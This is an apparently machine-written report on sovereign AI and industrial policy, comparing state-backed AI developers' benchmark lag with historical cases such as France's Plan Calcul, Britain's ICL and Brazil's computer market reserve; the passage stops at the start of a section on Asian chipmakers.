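# State support, market protection and which AI developers reach the frontier

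## What counts as the AI frontier, and how a state can help a firm reach it

Governments in Europe, Asia, the Gulf and North America now fund domestic AI developers, buy from them, own shares in them or shield them from foreign competitors. A developer here is a firm that trains large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and computer code and increasingly carry out whole tasks on a computer. The most capable models come from a few firms in the United States and China. Those two countries want to keep their lead, and governments elsewhere want a domestic model close to that level. This effort is usually called sovereign AI, meaning government-backed work to reduce a country's dependence on foreign models, data or computing power. A national champion is a firm that a government favours so that the country has a strong competitor in the industry.

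Whether such firms can reach the frontier and stay there is mostly a question of industrial policy. It also matters for safety, because the number of developers near the frontier affects how hard they race and how many an inspector would have to monitor.

The worry about dependence became concrete in June 2026. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce told the developer Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. International access to the more widely used one did not return until 1 July. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft released without peer review, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) compare this with satellite navigation. Because the United States kept the power to deny GPS to others in a crisis, Europe, Russia and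 China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that the same remedy works for AI, because they think a middling state can control where models run, what data they can access and who governs them, but cannot train models at the leaders' pace.

### Measuring the distance

The frontier is the capability of the best AI models in existence at a given date. A developer's lag is the time between the frontier reaching some level of capability and that developer reaching it. A developer is frontier-adjacent if its lag is about a year or less.

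Capability has no natural unit, so people compare models by their average scores across several tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models from many developers, publishes a widely cited average called the Intelligence Index. Version 5, released on 27 October 2026, combines nine tests and gives equal weight to four areas: office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. In one coding test, the model gets 132 tasks from real open-source software projects, and graders judge whether a project's maintainer would accept each change.

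The table gives version 5 scores for seven developers. All date from 27 October except Mistral's, which comes from a snapshot that the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) took on 2 November.

| Developer | Country | Model | Score | Main form of state help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | Limits on chip exports to Chinese rivals |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6 Astra | 57 | Limits on chip exports to Chinese rivals |
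| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | Limits on chip exports to Chinese rivals |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | Home market closed to the leading American models |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | Home market closed to the leading American models |
| Zhipu AI | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 | Closed home market; state funds among its shareholders |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral Large 4 | 26 | Public investment and government purchases |

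Meta, the American owner of Facebook, is about level with Google here, at 50, judging by the margins in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

Moonshot trails the leader by 12 points on version 5. On the previous version, the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer publishes, so that others can run and modify it) trailed by only 3. In July 2026, on a still earlier version, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The gap may have widened partly because 60% of version 5 rests on private questions or withheld answers, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model towards the test, whether on purpose or not. Harder science questions probably also contributed, since Kimi scores 34% on a set of research tasks, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. The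 published scores don't separate the two explanations. The same Kimi model beats every other model on a test of work at a computer's command line.

The scores hide other things as well. Raschka points out that the tests are mostly in English, so a French or Korean developer whose model excels in its own language gets little credit for it. Effort matters a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on its lowest setting and 58 on its highest, at ten times the cost per task, so "the frontier" depends partly on what the user will pay. (Even the low setting beats DeepSeek and Zhipu on their highest.)

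The top row also went out of date within weeks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 59, and then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis' live ranking, *Comparison of Models*, has Fable 5.2 on top but uses a slightly revised version of the index, 5.0.1, so some of that jump may come from the change in scoring. The blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had caught up with Fable by late November on a rival index from the research institute Epoch AI.

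None of these numbers measures the lag in time. Converting the 12-point gap into months requires knowing when the leaders first scored 46 on the same test, and few older models have been tested on it. Of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery, 15 had a version 5 score. Published estimates mostly put the best Chinese models several months behind the leaders.

### Support and protection

State support means public money or resources given to a firm as grants, loans, equity, computing power, data or guaranteed purchases. Market protection means rules that keep foreign competitors out of the home market or put them at a disadvantage there. These rules can be tariffs, import quotas, licences that foreign firms cannot get, data rules that only local firms can meet, or tenders that exclude foreign bidders.

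Governments often combine support with protection, but the two work differently. Taxpayers fund support, which appears in the public accounts, and the firm may still have to compete with foreign firms for every customer. Under protection, customers face higher prices or a worse product, and nobody has to approve any public spending. Protection also removes the easiest check on whether the firm is any good, which is whether customers choose it over the alternatives. In AI, customers could lose a lot, because they include banks, software firms and the people who defend computer networks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the losses in productivity and cyber defence when a foreign government cuts a country off from the best models. A country that shut those models out itself would lose much the same.

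Export controls fit neither definition neatly. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which handicaps Chinese developers in every market, not just the American one. The June 2026 order had nearly the opposite effect, because a supplier that withdraws its product from foreign customers helps developers in those customers' countries.

### The infant-industry argument and its tests

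The classic case for helping a firm that cannot yet compete is the infant-industry argument. Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury Secretary, made it in the early 1790s, and the German economist Friedrich List took it up in 1841. The argument is that a new firm is small and inexperienced, so its costs are higher than those of foreign rivals that have had time to grow. In open competition it would fail before it could learn, but a few years of protection would let it gain enough experience and scale to lower its costs and compete unaided.

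Stated like that, the argument would justify almost any subsidy. John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher and economist, accepted protection only if it was temporary and the industry had good prospects of later competing without it. The Irish economist Charles Bastable added that the later gains must exceed the cost of the protection. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government spends $1 billion a year for ten years and then stops. At a discount rate of 5%, the industry would then have to bring the country about $630 million a year, for ever, to pay that back. An industry that survives without support but brings in $300 million a year would pass Mill's test but fail Bastable's.

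A firm whose later profits will cover its early losses should be able to raise private money instead of relying on the state, and some firms do. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. But capital on that scale is hard to find outside the United States, and some of the gains never reach investors, as when engineers train at one firm and then start another. Security of supply is also a gain of this kind, and since June 2026 a government can fairly count insurance against a cut-off as a benefit when applying Bastable's test. The value of that insurance depends on how far the domestic model lags, because one that is three years behind is a poor substitute for the model that was cut off. It also depends on the alternatives, and keeping a copy of someone else's open-weight model to run on domestic machines costs much less. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend doing this, but warn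 that the producing country could stop publishing the next generation.

The main objection to state support comes from János Kornai, a Hungarian economist who studied state firms under socialism. Many lost money year after year, but none closed. Kornai explained this by what he called the soft budget constraint. A firm that expects the state to cover its losses has less reason to improve, and its managers learn that they gain more from dealing with the ministry than from running the factory well.

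This can happen even to a competent and honest government. Suppose it has put $1 billion into a developer whose model has turned out mediocre, and another $500 million would produce something worth $600 million to the country. The first billion can't be recovered, so the second payment makes sense on its own. The firm's managers could foresee this from the start, so the threat to stop paying never had much force. That undermines Mill's test, which relies on the help ending. The problem is probably worst with a single national champion, because a government with three candidates can drop one and still have a domestic model.

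The American leaders arguably have soft budgets too. Woodward and Rogoyski describe firms whose borrowing far exceeds their earnings and which depend on the market's continued confidence. But private investors can sell and leave, which a ministry mostly can't do once it has announced a national champion.

### A target that moves

The infant-industry argument is strongest when the technology that protected firms are trying to master isn't changing. The economist Réka Juhász found in 2018 that French regions cut off from British trade by the Napoleonic blockades went on to expand mechanised cotton spinning faster than regions that kept trading. The machines already existed, and a mill that learnt to run them well could profit from that skill for years.

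A developer that spends two years matching today's best AI model will find that its customers have moved on to a better one. Its costs have fallen, as List said they would, but it still can't sell its model at the leaders' price. The leaders have meanwhile gained two more years of experience and revenue, so the advantage that protection was meant to erase has grown. Mill's test also no longer has a fixed date, because a firm can remain "two years from competing unaided" for a decade. An official deciding whether to renew its grant can't easily distinguish that from progress.

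How bad this is depends on two rates. The first is the growth in what the leaders spend. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing 2024 work by Ben Cottier and colleagues, say the cost of a leading model multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year, or by between 4 and about 12 over two years. The estimate predates the spending of 2025 and 2026, so it deserves some caution.

The second rate, at which researchers find ways to get the same capability from less computing power, works in the follower's favour. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by nearly a factor of three a year. Three is only a rough figure, because their range ran from five months to fourteen, or a factor of between 5.3 and 1.8 a year. Their data also stop in 2023, before the current generation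 of models that reason at length before answering.

### How the two rates set the lag

Put these together and a rough formula for the lag follows. Both the formula and the results below are this report's own arithmetic. Let F be the cost of today's frontier model, B the follower's budget, e the yearly efficiency gain and b the yearly growth of the follower's budget (1 if it is flat). After t years today's frontier capability costs F divided by e to the power t, while the follower has B times b to the power t. The follower can afford that capability once the two are equal, which gives

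lag = ln(F/B) / ln(e × b)

If a follower has a flat budget equal to a tenth of what the frontier model cost, and efficiency improves by a factor (e) of 3 a year, its lag is ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1 years. With Ho and colleagues' range for e, the lag could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.9 years.

Now suppose frontier spending grows 3.5 times a year while the follower's budget stays flat. After two years, the ratio F/B has risen from 10 to 122.5, and the lag is 4.4 years. The follower's models have kept improving, but its lag has grown by more than a year for each year that passed.

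If both budgets grow 3.5-fold a year, F/B stays at 10 and the lag stays near one year (0.98). A follower can therefore remain frontier-adjacent on a tenth of the leaders' money, but a programme that starts at $100 million has to reach $1.2 billion after two years and $4.3 billion after three, and few ministries budget that way. A one-off grant does much less. Tripling a flat budget cuts the lag by exactly one year at e = 3, but 3.5-fold annual growth in frontier spending cancels that gain in under eleven months.

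The formula leaves out copying, talent and access to chips. Copying shortens the lag, because a follower can avoid much of the original expense by training its model on a leader's answers or starting from somebody else's open-weight model. However, copying only lets it match what others have already achieved. Talent could lengthen or shorten the lag. The formula assumes that every efficiency gain reaches the follower at once, but in practice only a few hundred people know the newest methods, and the leaders pay them very well. On the other hand, Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University figures in which the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, which ought to make hiring easier elsewhere.

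Chips are the formula's most awkward omission, because money does not automatically turn into computing power. Two countries control about 90% of the computing power that developers use to build and run frontier systems. A follower in a third country may have the budget but still have to wait for the hardware, and a Chinese developer may find no legal seller.

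## French and British mainframe makers, 1964 to 1990

In May 1965, the American government refused to license the export of a Control Data 6600, then the world's fastest computer, to the French Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted it partly for designing a hydrogen bomb. Mounier-Kuhn (2013), in *Les supercalculateurs*, traces the refusal to August 1963, when President Kennedy made any American help depend on France's nuclear policy and its integration into NATO. A directive of April 1964 then ruled out any assistance to the French weapons programme, according to a later memorandum in the US State Department's published records.

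France had also just lost its largest computer maker. Compagnie des Machines Bull ran short of money in the early 1960s, and in 1964 the American firm General Electric bought control of it. The French government had blocked an earlier offer and looked for French investors, but couldn't find enough of them. So American officials could stop France from buying a powerful computer, and France no longer had a big firm of its own that might build one. (The American order of June 2026 on AI models has left other governments with a similar worry.)

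### Plan Calcul and CII

De Gaulle's government approved Plan Calcul, or "computing plan", in July 1966. The plan created a new firm, Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), and a government office to direct the work. French industrial groups formed CII from their small computer subsidiaries to make mainframes, the large central computers that companies and ministries used for payroll, records and scientific calculation.

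Plan Calcul did very little to protect France against being cut off from the largest computers. The Americans had refused France a giant scientific machine, but CII's main task was to make mid-sized computers for business and administration. Its plans for a large one, the P4, were very vague according to Mounier-Kuhn, and it never brought one to market. In October 1966, before CII had delivered anything, the French and American finance ministers agreed to lift the embargo for the civil side of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had a Control Data 6600 a year later and a large IBM machine in 1968. The weapons division stayed barred, but France still tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968. In the mid-1970s the same division was trying to buy another American computer, the Control Data 7600. Kissinger, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, described the "very great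 practical and symbolic significance" that the French government attached to it.

CII's early 10070 was an American computer, the Sigma 7 from Scientific Data Systems, sold under a French name. CII's engineers developed their own Iris range from it. The most powerful model, the Iris 80, came out around 1970, and CII sold about a hundred of them. Mounier-Kuhn rates it as equal to IBM's 360/60, announced in 1964. More generous comparisons are with the 360/75 and 360/85, which reached customers in 1966 and late 1969. CII's best machine therefore trailed its IBM equivalent by between one and six years, and that equivalent was well short of the frontier, which by then was Control Data's 7600.

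Peter Hall, a former executive of the British computer maker ICL, wrote in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2005) that France spent £139 million of public money on its computer industry between 1966 and 1975, and that West Germany spent £365 million between 1967 and 1975. IBM made a profit of $651.5 million in 1967 alone, according to the website History of Computer Communications. At $2.40 to the pound, France's total support was about $330 million, or about half of IBM's profit that year.

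French officials had hoped to avoid an arsenal system, in which the state commissions, funds and buys a product as it would a warship. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the programme's archives, concludes that they ended up with roughly that. The state became the programme's funder, entrepreneur and client.

### From Unidata to Bull's losses

CII's managers looked for partners. In July 1971 engineers from CII and ICL signed a technical outline for a joint range of processors. CII had insisted that its future machines handle data in the same way as IBM's, and ICL had changed its own plans to accommodate this. Then the French government approved another round of Plan Calcul money, and CII withdrew. This account comes from Virgilio Pasquali, who signed the outline for ICL. He doesn't establish that the money caused the withdrawal, but new funds would plausibly have made an awkward compromise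 less attractive.

In 1973 CII joined Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in Unidata, a venture to design and sell one compatible European range. Unidata collapsed after the French government decided in 1975 to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull instead. Honeywell had acquired Bull in 1970 when it bought General Electric's computer business. French shareholders got a narrow majority of the merged firm, so France recovered control of Bull a decade after losing it, but with an American partner.

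President Mitterrand's government nationalised Bull in 1982. The firm returned to profit in the mid-1980s and bought Zenith Data Systems, an American maker of personal computers, in 1989. In 1990 Bull lost about 6.8 billion francs, or well over $1 billion.

### ICL and its largest customer

Britain started from a stronger position. In 1962 the electrical firm Ferranti and Manchester University switched on the first Atlas, then one of the most powerful computers in the world. Hall, who ran Ferranti's computer department at the time, recalls £300,000 of public research money, a £3.5 million order from the UK's Atomic Energy Authority, and large losses. His contacts at Boeing wanted an Atlas, but its senior managers wouldn't buy a foreign machine while the company depended on American defence contracts. Ferranti sold its computer business to a larger British firm, International Computers and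 Tabulators (ICT).

According to Pasquali, ICT had more customers in Britain than IBM in 1964 but only about 2% of the world market. Another former executive, David Talbot, doubts that ICT led IBM in Britain, and the two men concluded that the British figure probably covered older punched-card equipment as well as computers.

ICT needed a loan guarantee and money for a large new machine. The technology minister, Anthony Wedgwood Benn, offered both on condition that ICT merge with English Electric's computer business. The merger created International Computers Limited (ICL) in 1968. The government put in £13.5 million and ended up with 10% of the shares.

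The government helped ICL more through purchasing. For any computer larger than an Atlas, departments would buy from ICL without inviting other bids if its price, performance and delivery were competitive. Hall thought this a strange rule, because a competitive ICL would have won the orders anyway. In practice, he says, civil servants worked with ICL to prove to themselves that each bid was competitive, and he thinks the firm might not have survived otherwise. Reay Atkinson, a former head of the government's computing agency, explains that the Treasury could accept the arrangement because the cost fell on the budgets of the departments that used the machines.

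ICL then sought direct aid, asking in late 1971 for £35 million towards a new range of mainframes. It raised the request to £107 million under a new chairman, cut it to £50 million under a new managing director, and got about £40 million. Most of that was £25.8 million for October 1973 to September 1976, which a minister confirmed in Parliament (Hansard, 1973). ICL was to repay 25% of any profit above 7.5% of its turnover. Hall says that ICL could easily hold its profit down to that threshold, and it repaid nothing. This is a clear case of the soft budget constraint, although Hall suspects that ministers never expected the money back.

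For a while the policy seemed to work. The same minister told Parliament in 1973 that ICL was, by general agreement, the only European firm level with IBM in its home market. The state raised its stake to 25%, and ICL grew by about 20% a year for the rest of the decade, according to BCS's *ICL a British flagship*. (Inflation was high, so real growth was a good deal lower.)

On 31 January 1979, IBM announced its 4300 series, which cut prices by a factor of three to four. ICL had no chips cheap enough to match it at the lower end. An unfavourable exchange rate and a recession also hurt ICL, and by early 1981 it needed about £50 million of new capital. The American maker Univac proposed to take over the whole company.

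Margaret Thatcher's government disliked industrial rescues, but it guaranteed up to £200 million of bank loans to ICL for up to two years, alongside £70 million of continued support from the company's main banks (Hansard, 1981). Ministers had a practical reason to act, because government departments had been buying ICL computers for more than a decade and moving their programs to another maker's machines was slow and expensive. Two weeks after the announcement, the minister Barney Hayhoe wrote that the guarantee gave "a welcome breathing space" but that the government's dependence on ICL computers raised further problems (letter listed by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation).

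ICL's new managing director, Robb Wilmot, cancelled its in-house chip development. Pasquali quotes his reason: "Even if we become competitive, we will only be competitive for a microsecond." Wilmot bought chip technology from Fujitsu of Japan instead, and ICL's mainframes became very profitable. STC, a British telecommunications firm, bought ICL in 1984 and sold 80% of it to Fujitsu in 1990 for roughly £740 million.

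### Why neither firm kept up

IBM's scale probably explains the most. Pasquali says that ICL's total revenue was smaller than IBM's research budget, yet ICL had to offer a machine to compete with every model in IBM's range. ICL planned its own new range in 1969 and began selling it in 1974, by which time IBM had replaced the machines that ICL's planners had in mind. The recovery of ICL's mainframes after 1981, once someone else was developing the chips, also fits this explanation. But other changes could also explain the recovery. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1981) describes new managers, cost-cutting and major redundancies, and the workforce fell from 33,000 in 1980 to 20,000 in 1985.

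Scale alone would not predict Fujitsu's lead over ICL. Fujitsu was also much smaller than IBM, yet in 1980 it could show ICL's visiting engineers chips well ahead of their own. Siemens had already turned to Fujitsu for large machines, and Bull later turned to another Japanese firm, NEC.

IBM's scale came partly from government money. Hall says that the American government paid IBM about $500 million in the 1950s for its work on SAGE, an air-defence system, and that this covered nearly 60% of IBM's development budget. That is more than France spent on Plan Calcul, even before adjusting for inflation. Kenneth Flamm's *Creating the Computer* describes the first commercial computers as direct copies or adaptations of machines for military users. Gannon's history of the European industry, which Tech Monitor reviewed, rejects as too simple the view that governments should stay out of the computer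 market.

Small home markets mattered too, and protection made it harder for firms to sell beyond them. British departments favoured ICL, and Hall says that selling to the state in France or Germany was virtually impossible for a British firm. A cross-border merger could have given firms a larger market, but their computer ranges were incompatible, and a customer who had to convert every program to move to another European range might as well move to IBM. Home market size can't be the whole explanation, though, because West Germany had a larger economy than Britain and a bigger programme than France, and Hall sees no clear sign that it did better.

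The loss of domestic competition is a weaker argument against the mergers than it seems. ICL had no large British rival after 1968, but it still had to beat IBM to win private customers in Britain. IBM held 70 to 80% of the mainframe market, so a leader evidently didn't need evenly matched rivals at home. The merger did its damage by leaving ICL with two incompatible product lines, ICT's 1900 and English Electric's System 4, which were very expensive to bring together in the new range. It also left ministers with no second British firm to turn to in 1981.

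Some evidence for competition comes from peripherals, such as printers and disk drives. Mounier-Kuhn, in *Les périphériques, un objet central*, finds that open tenders and a variety of possible suppliers maintained and increased competition in France under Plan Calcul. SPERAC, the closest to a national champion in peripherals, did not last long.

The effect of captive public customers is harder to judge. Archives of IT says ICL relied almost entirely on the British public sector, which seems too strong for a firm that matched IBM across the whole home market. Hall also denies that the orders made ICL lazy. He remembers exceptional efforts to deliver on time and at a fixed price, though as a former executive he has an interest in saying so. Atkinson, who was on the buying side, complains more about the officials, saying that they spent their time arguing over which contracts the preference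 covered and that nobody planned for the industry. The guaranteed orders clearly didn't prepare ICL for a price war. Its continental European business was small and mostly unprofitable from at least the mid-1970s, and its crisis came when IBM cut prices.

The shift to small computers came too late to explain that crisis. IBM launched its personal computer in August 1981, five months after the rescue. CII had even done well with a small machine, the Mitra 15 minicomputer, which sold nearly 8,000 units between 1971 and 1985, mostly in France. The shift better explains Bull's losses around 1990, and IBM itself lost billions of dollars in the next few years.

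More money might not have changed the result. Britain's £13.5 million and £40 million together were well under half of the French total, yet ICL was the stronger firm throughout the 1970s. ICL had inherited ICT's customers, whereas an American company had Bull's customers when CII began.

### Skills and suppliers

Defenders of the programmes point to the institutions and expertise they created or preserved. According to Bull's own history, Plan Calcul created the public research institute now called Inria. In Britain the best evidence is ICL's agreement with Fujitsu. Talbot recalls that Fujitsu was reluctant to supply ICL at first but became more willing as its respect for ICL's engineers grew. Those engineers had the design software and experience to turn Fujitsu's chips into new mainframes that ran ICL customers' existing programs, whereas a country without such engineers could only have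 resold a foreign machine.

ICL, Bull and Siemens also began working together on common software standards in 1984, so that customers could change supplier without rewriting their software. The effort grew into X/Open, which had 21 member companies by 1990, including most of the world's large computer firms. Talbot counts it as the only strategic collaboration that succeeded, though arguably "too little too late".

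No one knows whether all this was worth the cost. Governments backed ICL out of national pride, and because they hoped for spin-offs and wanted self-sufficiency in defence. Campbell-Kelly (1993), in *ICL and the American Challenge*, observes that nobody has quantified these reasons. Bastable's test requires such a figure, and the figure would have to leave out engineers who would have found similar work anyway, some of them at IBM's laboratories in Hampshire and near Nice.

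## Brazil's reserved computer market, 1977 to 1992

Brazil shut foreign firms out of part of its computer market, whereas Britain and France gave their computer makers money and orders but still let IBM sell. In 1976 IBM tried to launch a minicomputer, a machine smaller and cheaper than a mainframe, in Brazil. Officials who wanted the country to develop its own computers responded by reserving the minicomputer market for domestic firms. In late 1977 they chose three Brazilian companies to make minicomputers alongside an existing company, Cobra, at first with technology bought from abroad. The military government later extended the reserve to personal computers, then usually called microcomputers.

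### How the reserve worked

IBM and other multinationals could keep making mainframes in Brazil, but only Brazilian firms could make and sell smaller computers. The Special Secretariat for Informatics (SEI), the agency that enforced the policy, judged imports mainly by whether a Brazilian firm offered a substitute, and could block them if one did. Brazilian computer makers couldn't license a design from abroad if local engineers could produce one, and they had to buy local parts wherever possible.

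SEI interpreted "substitute" broadly. In 1987 it refused to let six Brazilian companies license MS-DOS, the Microsoft operating system that most personal computers ran on, because a Brazilian firm, Scopus, sold a "functionally equivalent" program called SISNE. The Los Angeles Times' *Will Keep Computer Import Limits* reported that SISNE resembled MS-DOS 3.0, which Microsoft had already replaced twice, and that no Brazilian program matched the newer versions. SEI apparently reasoned that a firm that had matched one version deserved protection while it worked on the next.

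The informatics law of 1984 formalised what officials had been doing for years (*Brazil Criticized for Aiding Computer Industry*, Los Angeles Times, 1987). It gave the reserve a firm legal basis, with the approval of Congress, just before the military handed power to civilians. It also set a limit of eight years, so the protection was officially temporary, as Mill required.

By the end of the 1980s the policy had little popular support. Fernando Collor promised during his presidential campaign to dismantle it by the end of 1992, and he started soon after taking office in 1990. Many customers immediately stopped buying Brazilian machines because they expected foreign ones soon. A 1991 law replaced the reserve with tax rebates for firms that manufactured and did research in Brazil.

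### Measuring the Brazilian industry

The best evidence on how the protected firms performed comes from Luzio and Greenstein (1995), *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*. They collected price lists that the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* published between October 1984 and July 1992, which gave them about 2,500 prices for 513 models of personal computer, all made by Brazilian firms. Their 1993 working paper of the same title describes the method in more detail.

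Raw prices are a poor measure of progress in computers, because a 1990 machine could do far more than a 1984 machine at the same price. Luzio and Greenstein therefore used what economists call a hedonic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a product adds to its price. In simplified form:

ln(price) = term for the quarter + term for the model's age + sum of (coefficient × feature)

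The features included memory, disk capacity and the type of processor. Doubling the memory, for example, was associated with a price about 28% higher. The term for the quarter captures price differences that the features and the model's age don't explain, so it tracks the price of an unchanged machine over time. If it falls from 0 to −0.5, the same machine costs 61% of what it did before.

For comparison, they used American figures from Berndt and Griliches, who had applied similar methods to 1,265 observations from 1982 to 1988. The table converts the quarterly Brazilian rates to yearly rates.

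| Quality-adjusted price of a personal computer | Yearly fall |
|---|---|
| United States, adjusted for inflation, 1982–88 | 28% |
| Brazil, adjusted for inflation, 1984–90 | 24% |
| Brazil, in dollars, 1984–90 | 17% |
| Brazil, adjusted for inflation, after 1990 | 32% |
| Brazil, in dollars, after 1990 | 48% |

The inflation-adjusted rates are probably the fairer comparison, because the Brazilian government twice froze the official exchange rate and later let it drift away from inflation. By that measure, the protected industry improved quickly, though slightly more slowly than the American one. The speed-up after 1990 also looks much smaller than it does in dollars.

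Luzio and Greenstein estimate that Brazilian computers lagged three to five years behind American ones in value for money. A Brazilian machine of 1985 offered the value that Americans got in mid-1981. By 1990 the lag was more than five years, and it shrank to about four once Collor began opening the market.

The working paper's price comparison is harder to accept. It lists a Brazilian computer as costing 87% more than its American equivalent in 1984, but only 18% more in 1987 and 27% more in 1988. If American prices were falling by 28% a year, an 18% gap amounts to a lag of about six months, and a three-year lag would make Brazilian prices 2.7 times the American ones. In the paper's regression, Brazilian prices fell by 58% after inflation between late 1984 and the third quarter of 1988. At 28% a year, American prices would have fallen by about 71% over that period, so the gap should have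 widened.

Separate evidence, however, suggests that the gap was narrow. Tigre and Botelho (1999), in *Brazil Meets the Global Challenge*, cite earlier work by Tigre that found Brazilian personal computers only 15% more expensive than British and French ones in 1989, before the market opened. The price gap of the late 1980s is therefore uncertain, and the well-known estimate of a three-to-five-year lag is less reliable than it looks. Brazil was behind in both sets of figures, but the longer lag fits better with what buyers did, since so many of them turned to smugglers and then abandoned the local product when they could.

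### Improving without catching up

An industry closes a gap only if it improves faster than the leaders do. Suppose Brazilian prices start at 1.87 times the American level, as in 1984, and prices in both countries fall by 28% a year. Ten years later, Brazilian computers are much cheaper but still cost 1.87 times as much as American ones, which is what American ones cost 1.9 years earlier. If Brazilian prices fall by only 24% a year, that lag grows to 2.9 years after six years. To match American prices in ten years, they would have to fall by about 32% a year.

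Several things made that pace hard to reach. Brazilian firms mostly copied American designs by reverse engineering, taking machines apart to work out how to build them. They could start only when the original was on sale, so they lagged by at least the time it took to copy it. The market was also small. By SEI's figures, production of legal microcomputers peaked at about 183,000 in 1986, and firms spread their sales over hundreds of models and hardly exported.

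The reserve's local-content rules also made computer firms buy transistors, capacitors and picture tubes from Brazilian suppliers, who charged two to five times the international price. Protecting the suppliers in effect taxed the computer makers, which makes it hard to judge how good those firms were themselves. Computer prices fell faster after 1990 partly because firms shut down inefficient product lines, but cheaper imported parts may also have helped.

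### Costs to users and a trade dispute

The 1993 working paper estimates that buyers lost $716 million between 1984 and 1988, or 33% of what they spent on legal machines. The published version lowered the share to nearly 20%. Both estimates depend on the doubtful price gap, and Luzio and Greenstein considered their figure a minimum because it leaves out what businesses could have done with better computers. Brazilian producers gained some of what buyers lost. A Macmillan economics textbook that draws on the 1995 article puts the buyers' loss in 1984 at $80 million and the producers' gain at $29 million. The net loss of $51 million was 0.02% of Brazil's GDP, and by 1986 it had risen to $164 million, or 0.06%.

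Those are small shares of a national economy, but the costs fell unevenly. Individuals willing to do without legal repairs could buy smuggled computers, and by one estimate smugglers had 65% of the market by 1991. Large companies and public bodies had to buy Brazilian because they were too easy to raid. These companies included exporters such as car makers, who needed computer-controlled machine tools to keep up with foreign competitors.

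The reserve also led to a dispute with the United States. President Reagan opened an investigation in September 1985 and suspended parts of it after Brazil promised to apply the law more flexibly. Brazil's refusal of MS-DOS revived the dispute. On 13 November 1987, Reagan announced that he intended to ban imports of Brazilian computer products and raise tariffs on other Brazilian exports, to offset American sales losses that he put at $105 million (Reagan Library, 1987). Brazil asked for consultations under GATT, the world trade agreement of the time.

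The threat seems to have worked without being carried out. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that by July 1988 Washington had backed off a serious sanctions threat, apparently this one, after Brazil passed a law to ease the tension. The United States did impose sanctions on Brazil that October, but over drug patents. The tariffs threatened over computers would have hit exporters in unrelated industries, so those industries bore part of the risk of protecting the computer industry.

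### Engineers, banks and the firms that survived

Tigre and Botelho make the best case for the reserve. They say it put tens of thousands of engineers into research and development, because a firm that couldn't license a foreign design had to produce its own. When the American company AT&T refused to license its Unix operating system, for instance, Cobra wrote a compatible one. Many of these engineers later worked in internet businesses, and Tigre and Botelho credit them with much of the internet's rapid spread in Brazil.

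The clearest commercial success was in banking. Brazil's size and high inflation gave banks good reason to process payments quickly, so they automated early and helped build up local suppliers. Three of these, Itautec, SID and Procomp, were still in business years after the market opened, and Itautec ranked second in the Brazilian computer industry, behind IBM.

The banks may not have needed the market reserve. They would have wanted automation anyway and might have bought it from IBM. But foreign firms had little reason to design equipment around Brazilian inflation, and the reserve gave local engineers time to learn what the banks wanted. Itautec belonged to the same group as a large bank, so it had a patient owner and a demanding customer. Its advantage came from knowing that customer, which mattered more in bank automation than having the newest hardware.

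Most other hardware makers closed, moved into services and distribution, or sold out to foreign companies. Luzio and Greenstein report that many engineers lost their jobs, and that those who stayed ended up as sales representatives for joint ventures with multinationals. Tigre and Botelho give a more positive account of the engineers, saying that many started small businesses, but they also show that jobs in the industry fell from 129,615 in 1988 to 100,100 in 1998. Rising productivity, which was cutting computer industry jobs worldwide, caused part of that fall.

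### Mill's and Bastable's tests

The industry as a whole failed Mill's test, because after about fifteen years of protection most of its hardware firms could not survive independently in an open market. The bank suppliers came closer to passing, but they still had state help, since the 1991 law's main tax rebate cut the final cost of production by 15%.

Macmillan's textbook also treats Bastable's test as settled, because an industry that never became competitive has no later profits to set against the early losses. That leaves out the engineers, on whom the defenders' whole case rests, and the measured losses are small enough that the engineers could change the result. If producers got back about 40% of the working paper's higher figure of $716 million for 1984 to 1988, roughly the share that the textbook's figures imply, the net loss was about $430 million. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent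 gain of $21.5 million a year would offset that loss. With 20,000 engineers, each would have to be worth about $1,100 a year more to Brazil than without the reserve.

That threshold isn't high, but the true one was higher, because the $430 million covers only five of the fifteen years and excludes the losses of firms that had to run on old or expensive computers. Some of the engineers would also have learnt similar skills without the reserve, and others emigrated. Brazil probably failed Bastable's test as well, although nobody has measured the two largest items, the losses of the firms that used computers and the later value of the engineers' training. Luzio and Greenstein suggested that a direct subsidy for research might have cost less. It could have paid for much of the same training while letting a car maker buy any computer.

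## State-supported chipmakers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Some protected firms have done far better than Brazil's computer makers. Japanese companies led the world in memory chips by the mid-1980s, and South Korea's Samsung overtook them in the early 1990s. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which the Taiwanese government founded in 1987, now makes most of the world's most advanced processors.

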